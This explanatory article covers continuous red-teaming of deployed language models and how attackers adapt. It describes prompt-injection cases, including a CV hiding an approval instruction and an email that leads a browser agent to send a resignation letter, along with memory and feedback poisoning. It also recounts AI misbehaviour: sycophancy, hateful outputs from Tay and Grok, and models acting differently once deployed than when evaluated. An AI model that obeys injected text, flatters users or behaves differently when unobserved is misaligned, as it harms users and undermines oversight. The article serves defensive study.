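# Continuous Red-Teaming of Deployed Language Models: Current News, New Contentious Terms and Adapting Attackers

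## What is continuous red-teaming of a deployed language model?

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail, as a hostile or careless user might. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. Its testers work mostly through prompts, the text the model receives as input, and look for answers that its makers would not want the public to see. In continuous red-teaming, testers keep testing the live product after release and update their prompts each time, whereas a static test reuses the same fixed set of prompts.

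The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as structured testing for weaknesses in an AI system, often done "in a controlled environment" and together with AI developers. A controlled environment suits testing before release, but conditions are harder to control in a live product because its software, its users and the news they ask about keep changing.

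The name "red-teaming" comes from war games. When the Prussian army took up *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop simulation, in 1812, blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red meant the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency brought the idea into computing with teams that played the attacker against classified systems, and AI developers later borrowed the term from cybersecurity. Thousands of people signed up for an August 2023 competition, co-hosted by the White House, to test eight language models at the hacker conference DEF CON. Afterwards, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University warned in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* that people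 were using the term for all kinds of AI testing, when red-teaming is one phase of a longer process. Majumdar and colleagues criticize most testers for attacking the model and neglecting the system around it.

### The model and the product

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains red-teaming work at Microsoft with the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. The assistant is built on a language model. When someone pastes a message into the model alone and asks for a summary, the only email it can see is that message. It has no access to an inbox or a record of earlier conversations, and it can't send anything.

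A deployed system is the whole product that the public uses, including the interface. Suppose a firm builds one around a language model. It writes standing instructions that the model receives before every request, such as to be brief and never give legal advice. It installs filters, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block whatever breaks a rule. It connects a search tool, so the model reads pages that strangers published that morning. It also adds a memory, so a remark from Monday can affect an answer on Friday.

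The deployed system may well respond differently from the bare model to the same message. If the message contains a word on the filter's list, the user gets a refusal, whereas the bare model would have produced a summary. If the search tool returns a rumour, the summary may repeat it. Anyone who knows the user's address can also add text to the model's input.

This is why a good result for a model is weak evidence about a product built on it. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that applications built on the same model can be open to very different attacks. Testers who attack only the model may find weaknesses that don't carry over to the product and miss others that exist only there. In one operation, their team at Microsoft got at private user data by learning which internal functions an application had, planting text that led it to write a script calling those functions, and then running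 the script. No single answer from the model alone would have revealed that route. The stakes also differ between products, since the same model might help with short stories in one and summarise patient records in another. The team had covered more than 100 products by October 2024, but it was reporting on its own company's work, and case studies like these are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

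When a system can take actions, its final answer may also fail to show what went wrong. For example, an assistant can forward a user's inbox to a stranger and still return a good summary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises testers to record the whole sequence of events, including every tool call and every time the system reads or writes memory.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and filters

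A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks are instructions in ordinary language, as CSET observes, so people with no access to the model's inner workings can experiment with them.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score each CV against the job's requirements. One candidate has hidden a sentence in his CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model follows the instruction. SQL injection, an older attack, similarly hides commands in data sent to a database, and engineers can prevent it by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language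 model has no such separation because it receives everything as one stretch of text to continue, which is why David C thinks nobody may ever fully fix the vulnerability.

OpenAI has reached much the same view, despite its commercial interest in a more optimistic one. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams on the web and says it is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Atlas is a web browser with an agent in it, a model that clicks and types on the user's behalf. In one demonstration, an attacking program put a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, mistook its contents for a legitimate instruction and sent the chief executive a letter of resignation.

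Specialists disagree about how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. The security foundation OWASP, in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection, a term it also applies when a user triggers unexpected behaviour by accident. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101* describes jailbreaking as an attacker's goal and prompt injection as a method that may achieve it. For a tester, the practical difference is where the hostile text comes from. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so the tester can type the attack into the chat box, but in the CV and resignation cases the user is the victim, so the tester has to plant material in the documents and messages that the system will read.

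A filter is an obvious defence against both. The simplest kind is a blocklist, a list of words or topics that make a system refuse or change the subject. David C is wary of blocklists as a defence against injection, because an attacker can rephrase the same instruction in endless ways. A blocklist may also stop a historian or a worried parent who uses a listed word for a good reason. Refusing or deflecting a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal, and a red team that counts only harmful answers will miss it.

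### Testing before release, monitoring, and attacking the live system

People often confuse three activities that find different things. The first is testing before release, when the developer can still hold the product back, the public isn't exposed to it, and engineers can freely examine the system's internals. Developers now automate much of this testing. For example, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) is a model that the company trained to find weaknesses before wider deployment.

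A deployed language model can behave differently in use than it did in testing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST study that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, notes that controlled tests leave out the variety of real use. It adds that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently once deployed. A product can also start failing tests it used to pass, even if its owner hasn't changed the code, because the company that supplies the underlying model has updated it without announcing it, according to *AI Assurance* (2026).

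Monitoring means watching what happens in real use, through logs, complaints and incident reports. Rao and colleagues define it more broadly as any measurement after release, including deliberate tests. In the narrower sense, monitoring is the best way to learn about uses that no tester imagined and how common a failure is among actual users. It can also warn of an attack in progress. An attacker usually needs several tries to refine an attack, so David C suggests checking the logs for failed attempts to use a tool.

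But monitoring can catch a failure only after somebody runs into it, and somebody then has to recognise it. The NIST study found that recognising failures is hard because correct answers to compare against are often late, expensive or missing, privacy limits what staff may read, and users don't report problems if reporting is a chore. A confident, false answer about last night's election may look the same in the logs as a true one.

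Continuous red-teaming searches for failures that users have not yet encountered or have not reported. OpenAI, for example, built an automated attacker to search for prompt injections that work against the browser agent in Atlas. When the attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model to resist them, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and sent the update to users. The company can also add techniques it sees real attackers using to this cycle, so the red team can use what monitoring finds. OpenAI's account supports the claim that such a cycle can find and fix real weaknesses in a live product. How much safer it made Atlas is harder to judge, because OpenAI gave no success rates from before and after the update.

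Old findings remain useful in continuous red-teaming. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends turning every successful attack into a regression test, which is rerun after a change to check that the old failure stays fixed. Regression tests are static by design and can't reveal new failures, so continuous red-teaming also needs new attacks.

A phrase that was harmless last month can become a slur over a weekend. Testing before release could not have included the new meaning. Monitoring would pick it up once enough people had used the phrase that way and a user had complained or an analyst had noticed. A red team that gathers new terms every Monday would test the model with it that Monday. But the team could easily miss that a few thousand teenagers were using the assistant to write break-up messages, which anyone reading a summary of the week's traffic would see immediately.

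### Two moving targets

Contentious terms are words, names or phrases whose meaning or acceptability people dispute. They include slurs, coded expressions and the names of divisive events. Two things change while a system is deployed: public vocabulary and events, and the methods that attackers know.

A deployed system can fail without an attacker because vocabulary and events change. A model learns from text that its developers collected up to some date, so its knowledge of the language gradually becomes outdated. The resulting loss of accuracy, in a model or in a test, is called temporal drift. For example, a user may innocently ask what a new expression means and the model explains its old, inoffensive sense, or a blocklist may prevent discussion of a place because of what happened there. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scheme for describing failures covers such cases, since its "actor" may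 be a scammer or an ordinary person who encounters a fault by accident. They also point out that benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which developers compare models, measure notions of harm that already existed when someone wrote the questions. Practitioners have no settled way to notice when a model is out of date, and participants at the workshops behind the NIST study raised the question "How to detect when a model becomes stale?"

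The request behind a jailbreak may be decades old, such as a demand for instructions that no responsible company would give out. If wording devised only a week ago gets that request past the model's training, the defence is out of date.

Changes in vocabulary and events need different tests from changes in attackers' methods. To test vocabulary and events, testers need new words in ordinary questions, which they can phrase as a normal user would, and a judge who knows what the words currently mean. They have to count needless refusals as well as offensive or false answers. To test against attackers' methods, testers can keep the same subject matter from month to month, but they need an adaptive attacker, a person or program that sees how the system responds and changes the next attempt accordingly. Even a good list of new expressions doesn't test the defences against such an attacker, because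 a skilled attacker seeking forbidden instructions will probably never ask about current news. Sometimes both problems occur together, as when users provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting racist tweets in 2016. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) mentions this case.

### How much a clean result proves

Testers usually score an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts or of test cases in which it produces the unwanted behaviour. These two rates can differ widely. If testers try each of 100 forbidden requests ten times, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed across 40 different requests, the attack success rate is 5% by attempt and 40% by test case.

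Repeated attempts matter because a language model can respond differently to the same input, as Rao and colleagues stress. A single pass is one draw from a range of possible answers. Call the probability of failure on one try p. The probability that the system gets through that try is 1 - p, and if the tries are independent, the probability that it gets through k of them in a row is (1 - p) multiplied by itself k times. The probability of at least one failure is whatever remains:

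1 - (1 - p)^k

If a model fails on 1% of tries, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 100 independent tries is 1 - 0.99^100, or about 63%. A team that makes 100 tries therefore has about a 37% chance of seeing no failures, and it would need 299 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The public makes far more tries than any team. At the same rate, a million conversations would produce about 10,000 failures.

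The imbalance is worse for rarer failures. If a model fails once in 10,000 tries, a test of 100 tries has about a 1% chance of finding a failure, while a million conversations still produce about 100 failures. Testers can't close that gap just by running more tries, so they have to target new terms and known weak points to make failures more common in the test than in ordinary traffic.

The formula also assumes that the tries are independent, and there are two common ways this assumption fails. The first is easy to overlook. Suppose the 1% failure rate comes from one question in 100 that always produces a failure, while the other 99 never do. Asking a single randomly chosen question 100 times then has only a 1% chance of exposing the fault, far below 63%, so it is better to vary the questions than to repeat one.

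The other is the adaptive attacker, who learns from each failed try. OpenAI's automated attacker could propose an injection, run it against a simulation of the browser agent, read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack several times before committing to a final version. Human attackers get less feedback, but they also learn from each refusal. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that handmade jailbreaks circulate widely on online forums, so a new attacker can start with methods that others took many tries to find. As attackers learn, p doesn't stay at 1%. If it starts there and rises by one percentage point with each try, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is about 43%, compared with less than 10% for an attacker who learns nothing.

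## How do public inputs change what a deployed system says?

An adaptive attacker improves with practice even against a system that never changes, but many deployed systems also change as people use them. The public's words and ratings can affect later answers in at least five ways. Some affect one person's chat for ten minutes, while others change everyone's answers for months, so a tester needs to know which ones a product is open to.

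### From one chat to every user

The fastest way is through the conversation itself. A model receives the whole exchange so far each time it writes a reply, so anyone who can use the system can change what it says next by typing a message. The effect ends with the conversation, and nobody else sees it unless the product publishes its replies, as a bot on a social network does.

Public posts can also reach the model before it replies, through a search tool or, for a bot on a social network, through a thread where someone has tagged it. A stranger can therefore affect an answer just by publishing something the system will read. A rumour or a popular joke may be enough, even without the disguised instruction used in prompt injection. The post can affect every user whose question leads the system to it, for as long as it stays online.

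A system with stored memory saves notes on what a user says and uses them in later conversations until someone deletes them. Usually only that user can write to the memory and see the effect. But if a product also saves notes while it reads a web page or an email, whoever wrote that text can try to plant a note, which is called memory poisoning. The user may find it hard to trace a wrong answer to its source, because the answer can come weeks after the text that caused it. A tester who opens a new account for every session will miss the problem, because each account starts with an empty memory.

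The public can also change a system by complaining about it. The operator, the company that runs the product, may respond by rewriting the standing instructions, which can take a few hours. Outsiders don't choose the new wording, but it applies to every user at once and stays until the operator changes it again. If the operator rushes the edit, there is also little time to test it.

User ratings usually take the longest to change what a system says. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply. The developer collects the clicks and later trains the model to give more of the kinds of reply that people liked. Any user can vote, and the resulting change affects everyone who uses the new version until the developer trains it away or returns to an older version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major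 updates to GPT‑4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in about a year. At that pace, a click could take weeks or months to have any effect.

### Tay and Ask Delphi

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter bot designed to write like a 19-year-old American woman and to learn from the people who talked to it. Microsoft had some reason for confidence, because its similar bot in China, Xiaoice, had held more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident. Twitter users soon began sending Tay racist and misogynist messages, and Tay began posting similar ones. Within 16 hours it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, and Microsoft suspended the account.

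The usual account of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, that its users taught it to be racist, may be only partly true. Many of the worst tweets came from a "repeat after me" function, which let a user dictate what Tay would post. It isn't publicly known whether Microsoft built that function or Tay picked up the habit from users. Other tweets weren't dictated. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. The difference matters to testers because one person can discover in a minute that a bot will repeat anything, but learned behaviour may appear only after many people have pushed the bot in the same direction for hours.

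Two days after the launch, Peter Lee of Microsoft published an apology that described the earlier testing. The company had built filters, run studies with varied groups of users and put Tay through stress tests. Lee wrote that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this "coordinated attack by a subset of people". His account suggests that Microsoft had tested Tay mostly with people who weren't working together to ruin it. Xiaoice's record was also weak evidence of how Tay would fare, because it came from a different public on different platforms.

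Microsoft's staff may also have tried to repair Tay while it was live. Abby Ohlheiser of the *Washington Post* noticed that several users were getting nearly identical replies in favour of gender equality, and suspected that employees had begun to edit the bot's tweets. Some users protested the supposed editing. On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test. It tweeted about drugs, then got stuck on one message, which it sent several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft replaced it that December with another chatbot, Zo.

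A system can embarrass its makers in much the same way without learning from its users. In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Ask Delphi, a website where visitors described a situation and a model called Delphi gave a short moral verdict. Researchers had trained the model on a fixed collection of judgements by paid online workers, and visitors' questions didn't retrain it as they came in. Even so, people flooded it with hostile questions, found wordings that produced racist and otherwise offensive verdicts, and shared screenshots. These faults were present at launch, and a red team could have found them before release by asking similar questions.

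### Separating helpers from trolls

Meta took precautions when it released a chatbot to learn from the public. It opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. The bot could search the web and keep a long-term memory visible to the user. People could rate each message and say what was wrong with it, but they first had to promise not to provoke offensive statements. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the developers' technical report, states that responsible learning of this kind needs algorithms "robust to adversarial behavior".

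BlenderBot 3 had problems before any such learning could have had much effect. Hearing reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (2022) that within days the bot was repeating stereotypes about Jews and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, responded in a note added to the launch announcement, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). She wrote that the demo had gathered 70,000 conversations, which Meta was going to use to improve the bot. If Meta had not yet done that training, the stereotypes probably came from the model's original training text or from its web searches.

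Pineau also wrote that users had flagged only 0.11% of the bot's replies as inappropriate, but that figure understated how often the bot was offensive. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed about 227,000 conversations from the first three and a half months and had three crowdworkers judge each message in a sample. The crowdworkers found 1.1% of the bot's messages inappropriate, while users had flagged about 0.1%. On those figures, at least nine in ten inappropriate replies were not flagged as inappropriate.

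The flags users did give were also unreliable. Of the 2,272 replies that users had marked as inappropriate, the crowdworkers rated 45.8% as good. Some users may have flagged these replies out of mischief and others because they honestly disagreed, but the totals don't separate the two. By Xu and colleagues' measure, about 30% of users were being hostile or sending toxic messages. They counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier, a program that sorts messages into safe and unsafe, flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they admit is fairly arbitrary.

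Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, measured how much harm such users can do to a model that learns from them. They took real messages that crowdworkers had already labelled safe or unsafe and assigned about ten to each invented user. "Helpers" kept the correct labels, while "trolls" swapped safe and unsafe 80% of the time. The researchers trained a small classifier on 200 of these messages and tested it on others whose labels were correct. Its error rate was 4% when every user was a helper and 31% when half were trolls.

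Ju and colleagues' simplest remedy was to discard any message whose label disagreed with the prediction of a classifier trained on other messages. This lowered the error rate to 19%. But a troll who mislabels one message usually mislabels others, so the researchers also counted how often each user's labels disagreed with the predictions. They dropped the worst users, then removed suspect messages from those who remained, and the error rate fell to 12%. If they had known exactly which labels were false, it would have fallen to 8%.

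The filter failed against one kind of troll, who sends only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise, such as insults without swear words, and labels them all safe. The error rate was 21% with no filter and 28% with the combined filter. Ju and colleagues think this happened partly because the training data held no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the classifier had little evidence that the troll's labels were wrong. A filter could also lack correctly labelled examples of a new coded slur if the first people to use and rate it were the ones who coined it.

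The experiment was small, and its proportion of trolls, one half, was high. It also covered only one round of training, so it didn't test whether errors would build up as a system kept learning from its users over many months. Still, judging users by their whole record also worked better on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3. Meta's later version, BlenderBot 3x, is the best evidence that learning from the public can improve a chatbot. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of its replies as good, against 85.3% for its predecessor. However, the developers did not rely on the public alone, as they also used the crowdworkers' labels to train the program that scored replies.

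### When sincere ratings mislead

User ratings can make a model worse even when nobody is attacking it. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. It gave a fuller explanation on 2 May.

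In this kind of training, the model writes replies to a prompt and the developer's software scores each one on several measures, such as whether it is correct, safe and likely to please users. The software combines the scores and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

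Giving more weight to users' clicks can change which reply a system favors. Suppose, hypothetically, that the main score gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the score from clicks gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks count for 10% of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though nobody's opinion of either reply has changed and no user has clicked in bad faith.

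The update got generally good results on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, and the small number of real users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, which wasn't the problem here. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for some time, but OpenAI's checks before launch didn't include a test for it. The company launched the update because users liked it, despite the experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

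The trial with real users was a weaker check than it looked, because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. If users tend to reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model trained on their clicks will flatter more and then do well in a trial that counts clicks. A useful test needed some other measure, such as an expert's opinion of whether the advice was good.

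By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It edited the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It also found that stored memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but found no evidence that it did so broadly. This is OpenAI's own account of its mistake, and neither of its posts gives figures for how sycophantic the model was before and after the update.

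### Planting a claim through ratings

If sincere votes can shift a model by accident, a dishonest user might shift it deliberately, an attack called feedback poisoning. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone with no special access could plant a false claim this way. Their attacker could only write prompts and rate the replies, so the attacker used prompts that led the model to produce the false claim some of the time, then rated those replies highly.

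The researchers worked with open models of about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In one experiment, they tried to make a model treat an invented animal as real by training it on 2,000 rated examples, 10% of them from the attacker and the rest from ordinary feedback. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about the animal, the model chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack.

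Choosing at random between two statements would pick the false one half the time, so the 51% result suggests that the model lost its preference for the truth. Only the 65% result is much of a sign that it came to prefer the falsehood. The attack had even less effect when the researchers asked open questions about the subject, and the model returned to its original answers in most of the factual experiments. False claims appeared in 16% of replies only after the researchers raised the total to 10,000 examples, half of them from the attacker. Most people ask chatbots open questions, so this evidence suggests that planting a fact is hard.

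Strengthening a bad habit that the model already had was much easier. After an attack with only 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the model used an insecure setting in 60% of its answers to open programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening an existing tendency is easier than adding a new belief that contradicts what the model learned before. If so, ratings may do more to spread a slur or stereotype that the model has already learned than to teach it a new one, though the researchers didn't test that.

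Honest users' ratings may not drown out an attacker's. In an experiment with false financial headlines, the model chose the false one 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time after training on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. The effect depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the total. The researchers attribute this to the attacker's ratings all pushing the model the same way, while ordinary ratings are about other things and do little to counter them.

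One determined person could supply 100 ratings. A filter based on each user's full record, like the one Ju and colleagues tested, might detect that person, but it would have little evidence to use if 100 new accounts gave one rating each. Hillel and colleagues did not include such a filter in their experiment, and they acknowledge that commercial products may have safeguards they could not examine. When they repeated the attack with another common training method, they called the effects comparable, but the figures they reported were much lower, at 11% for the two-statement questions and 5% for the open ones. The attack clearly works on small models in a laboratory, but how well it would work on ChatGPT is unknown.

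### Grok repeats the thread

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on X, formerly Twitter. When a user tags it in a post, it reads the thread and responds. Czopek reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) that xAI changed the bot's published instructions over the weekend of 4 July 2025 to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025), xAI had also told it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased.

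Another update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The next day Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without being asked to. xAI switched it off on X about 16 hours after the update. In an apology partly reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company attributed the behaviour to old instructions that the update had added by mistake.

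xAI's engineers looked for the cause by experimenting with the instructions to see which lines made a difference. They blamed three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to reflect them in its response. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

The instruction to reflect the tone of a thread explains how hate speech could spread from the thread to Grok. The earlier posts were already part of the model's input, and the instruction told Grok to match their tone, which in an abusive thread meant writing more abuse. According to xAI, Grok prioritized this instruction over responding responsibly or refusing. Its reply then became part of the thread, so if somebody tagged it again, its input could include its own abuse along with everyone else's.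 A single user could trigger this without any retraining of the model.

It's harder to say how much three lines of text were to blame. xAI maintained that the underlying model was not at fault. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", while Czopek thought that its training and the material it gathers had probably contributed too. These explanations are compatible, because an instruction to match a thread's tone can elicit antisemitic language only from a model already able to produce it. Only xAI could repeat the experiments, and the company benefits from an explanation that doesn't blame its main product.

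xAI had a testing procedure that sounds reasonable. Before it connects a new model to Grok's account on X, it tests the model alone and then red-teams the complete system, with its instructions and tools, against the kinds of people who use X. But the update of 7 July changed the code that feeds the model and left the model alone. Either it skipped those tests or they missed its effect. Afterwards xAI deleted the instructions and ran the system again on simulations of the posts and threads that had set it off, which amounts to a regression test. It had also acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, the company said in a statement that CBS News reported.

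Public posts about the incident then changed Grok's answers. xAI had just released Grok 4, and users who asked for its surname sometimes got an offensive answer. On 15 July, Willison (2025), a software developer, quoted xAI's explanation that Grok has no surname, so it searched the web for one and found a viral meme about the bot calling itself "MechaHitler", as it had done the week before. xAI changed the instructions again.

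Grok's posts caused trouble again in March 2026. Reuters' *X investigating “racist and offensive” posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026) cites a Sky News report from 8 March that X's safety teams were urgently looking into hateful, racist posts the bot had produced in response to users' prompts. X and xAI didn't immediately comment, and Reuters couldn't immediately verify the video attached to the report. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Ofcom, the British media regulator, told X it was still concerned about how the platform handled illegal hate content. That warning was about how well X removes such content and doesn't show what X's inquiry into Grok found.

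### Which test would have caught which failure?

Scheduled tests can miss a fault that begins and ends between them. Suppose a team tests every T hours, and a fault begins at a random moment and lasts 16 hours, as Tay's whole first run and Grok's bad update both did. If T is at least 16, the chance that a test falls within those hours is 16/T. That is 16/168, or about 10%, for a weekly test and 16/24, or about 67%, for a daily one. When the daily test catches the fault, the public will have been exposed to it for eight hours on average. Even these figures assume that the test includes a prompt that triggers the fault.

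Catching Grok's failure on 8 July required testing at the time of the update. A simple test could have run the whole system on a few dozen threads that already contained hateful posts, before and after the change, and compared the replies. Old threads would have worked because the fault lay in copying a thread's tone, regardless of the thread's age. Tay needed testing before launch by a group that worked together for hours to corrupt the bot, because Microsoft had overlooked that kind of coordinated attack.

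The GPT‑4o update also needed a check before release. Testers needed to play someone who wants encouragement for a bad decision, and to judge the reply by some standard other than whether that person would enjoy it. Current news would have been of little use in this check, because the problem wasn't the model's opinions on the week's events. Testers could have run much the same scripts on every update for years.

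Poisoned ratings are harder to detect. Testers should look for them after each round of training, before the new version is released, but an attacker can choose any claim and testers can't ask about everything. General tests of ability won't reveal the attack either, since the models that Hillel and colleagues poisoned scored about as well as before on a broad test of knowledge. Testers could instead list the names and claims that recur in the rated conversations, particularly new ones, and ask both the old and new versions open questions about each. Reuters reported neither the prompts behind the racist posts of March 2026 nor any change to the system, so it is unclear which test was needed in that case.

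Grok 4's response when asked its surname is the clearest case for running scheduled tests with the current week's material. A tester who asked the question on 1 July couldn't have found the meme because it didn't exist yet, but by the middle of the month it was widespread online. Testing prompts that contained newly contentious words might also have missed the fault, because the question was ordinary and the offensive word came from the search results.

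## Why do safety tests go out of date as vocabulary changes?

Grok 4 gave offensive answers about its surname because of a meme that was only days old. Vocabulary also changes, though usually more slowly and with less publicity. A static test contains prompts or posts collected at a particular time, often each labeled harmful or harmless. It lacks words coined later, and some of its labels may now be wrong because the meanings of words have changed.

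Researchers have studied this problem mostly in hate-speech detection, where a program decides whether a post is hateful. Detecting hate speech is a different task from answering users well, but a deployed system has to do both. A filter can't block abuse it doesn't recognise, and a judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers) will pass an abusive answer if it mistakes the abuse for an innocent remark.

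### Four kinds of change

The simplest change is a new word. A test from 2018 can't contain "doomscrolling", for example, which means spending too long reading bad news online. *NEO-BENCH* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) collects 2,505 words and phrases from around 2020 to 2023, including "doomscrolling", to test language models.

An old word can also gain a new meaning. "Snowflake" has become an insult, and in Britain so has "gammon", a kind of ham, which is now used as a political insult. The old meaning usually survives, which Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, call polysemy retention. A detector therefore has to work out which meaning the writer intended, and a label from before the change may be right for only some sentences.

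Some words keep their meaning but become more offensive after an event. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of certain terms for Asian communities, which became more offensive during the Covid-19 pandemic. A slur can also become less offensive when its targets reclaim it.

The fourth kind is coded language, which speakers choose because outsiders will miss its meaning. A dog whistle is an expression that has an ordinary meaning for most people and a second, often hateful, meaning for a small group. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "cosmopolitan", which most people take to mean "worldly" but some antisemites use to mean "Jewish". A speaker who is challenged can claim to have meant the ordinary sense.

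Dog whistles go out of date faster than most words because they stop working once they are widely recognized. In 1988, George Bush's presidential campaign ran an ad about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed violent crimes while on furlough. Critics soon publicly called the ad racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that in Congress, Horton's name was at first associated with very conservative speakers, but more liberal speakers soon began using it too, and it stopped working as a dog whistle. A list of known dog whistles may therefore contain many that their users have already abandoned.

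Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles and asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, what they meant. GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of its answers when the prompt neither defined "dog whistle" nor hinted at a secret meaning, and in 54.3% when the prompt did both. A tester who asks what a word "secretly" means will therefore get a much better result than the system would in ordinary use, where nobody gives that hint. GPT-3 also did worse on expressions from the internet (29.4%) than on those from formal politics (56.0%).

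The researchers then took 237 hateful sentences with a gap where the name of a group would go. They filled the gap with the group's ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle, and ran the sentences through Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity. On average, the sentences scored as much less toxic with a dog whistle than with the group's ordinary name, even though the rest of the sentence was the same.

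### Scores that fell between 2017 and 2022

*Hatevolution*, published in June 2025, is the most direct attempt to measure how much such changes affect static tests. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, many smaller open models and two commercial services, Perspective API and OpenAI's Moderation API. In the first experiment, they asked the models to classify 3,000 English-language Reddit posts from a Singaporean collection, dated 2017 to 2022, as "respectful" or "toxic", and scored the results for each year separately.

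Their score, F1, combines two measures. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flags. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful. A model can get perfect recall by flagging everything, but its precision will be poor, so F1 takes a kind of average that is low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers also calculated F1 for the non-hateful posts, where recall means the share of them that the model correctly lets through.

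GPT-4o had the best average over the six years, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Most of the other models also got worse on hateful posts and better on non-hateful ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that the models rely on older associations, such as "gammon" with ham, and so fail to recognise newer insults. If so, recall on hateful posts should have fallen.

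*Hatevolution* doesn't report recall by year, but we can estimate it from the published scores using our own calculation, which is not in the paper. We start with FLAN-T5-small, one of the weakest models, which scored zero on hateful posts in every year, almost certainly because it labelled every post non-hateful. If so, its recall on non-hateful posts was 100%, and its precision was the share of posts that were non-hateful, s. Its F1 on non-hateful posts was therefore 2s/(1 + s), which gives s = F1/(2 - F1).

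FLAN-T5-small labelled every post non-hateful, yet its F1 on non-hateful posts rose from 0.6708 in 2017 to 0.8278 in 2022. Because the model always gave the same answer, these scores imply that the non-hateful share of the posts rose from 50.5% to 70.6%.

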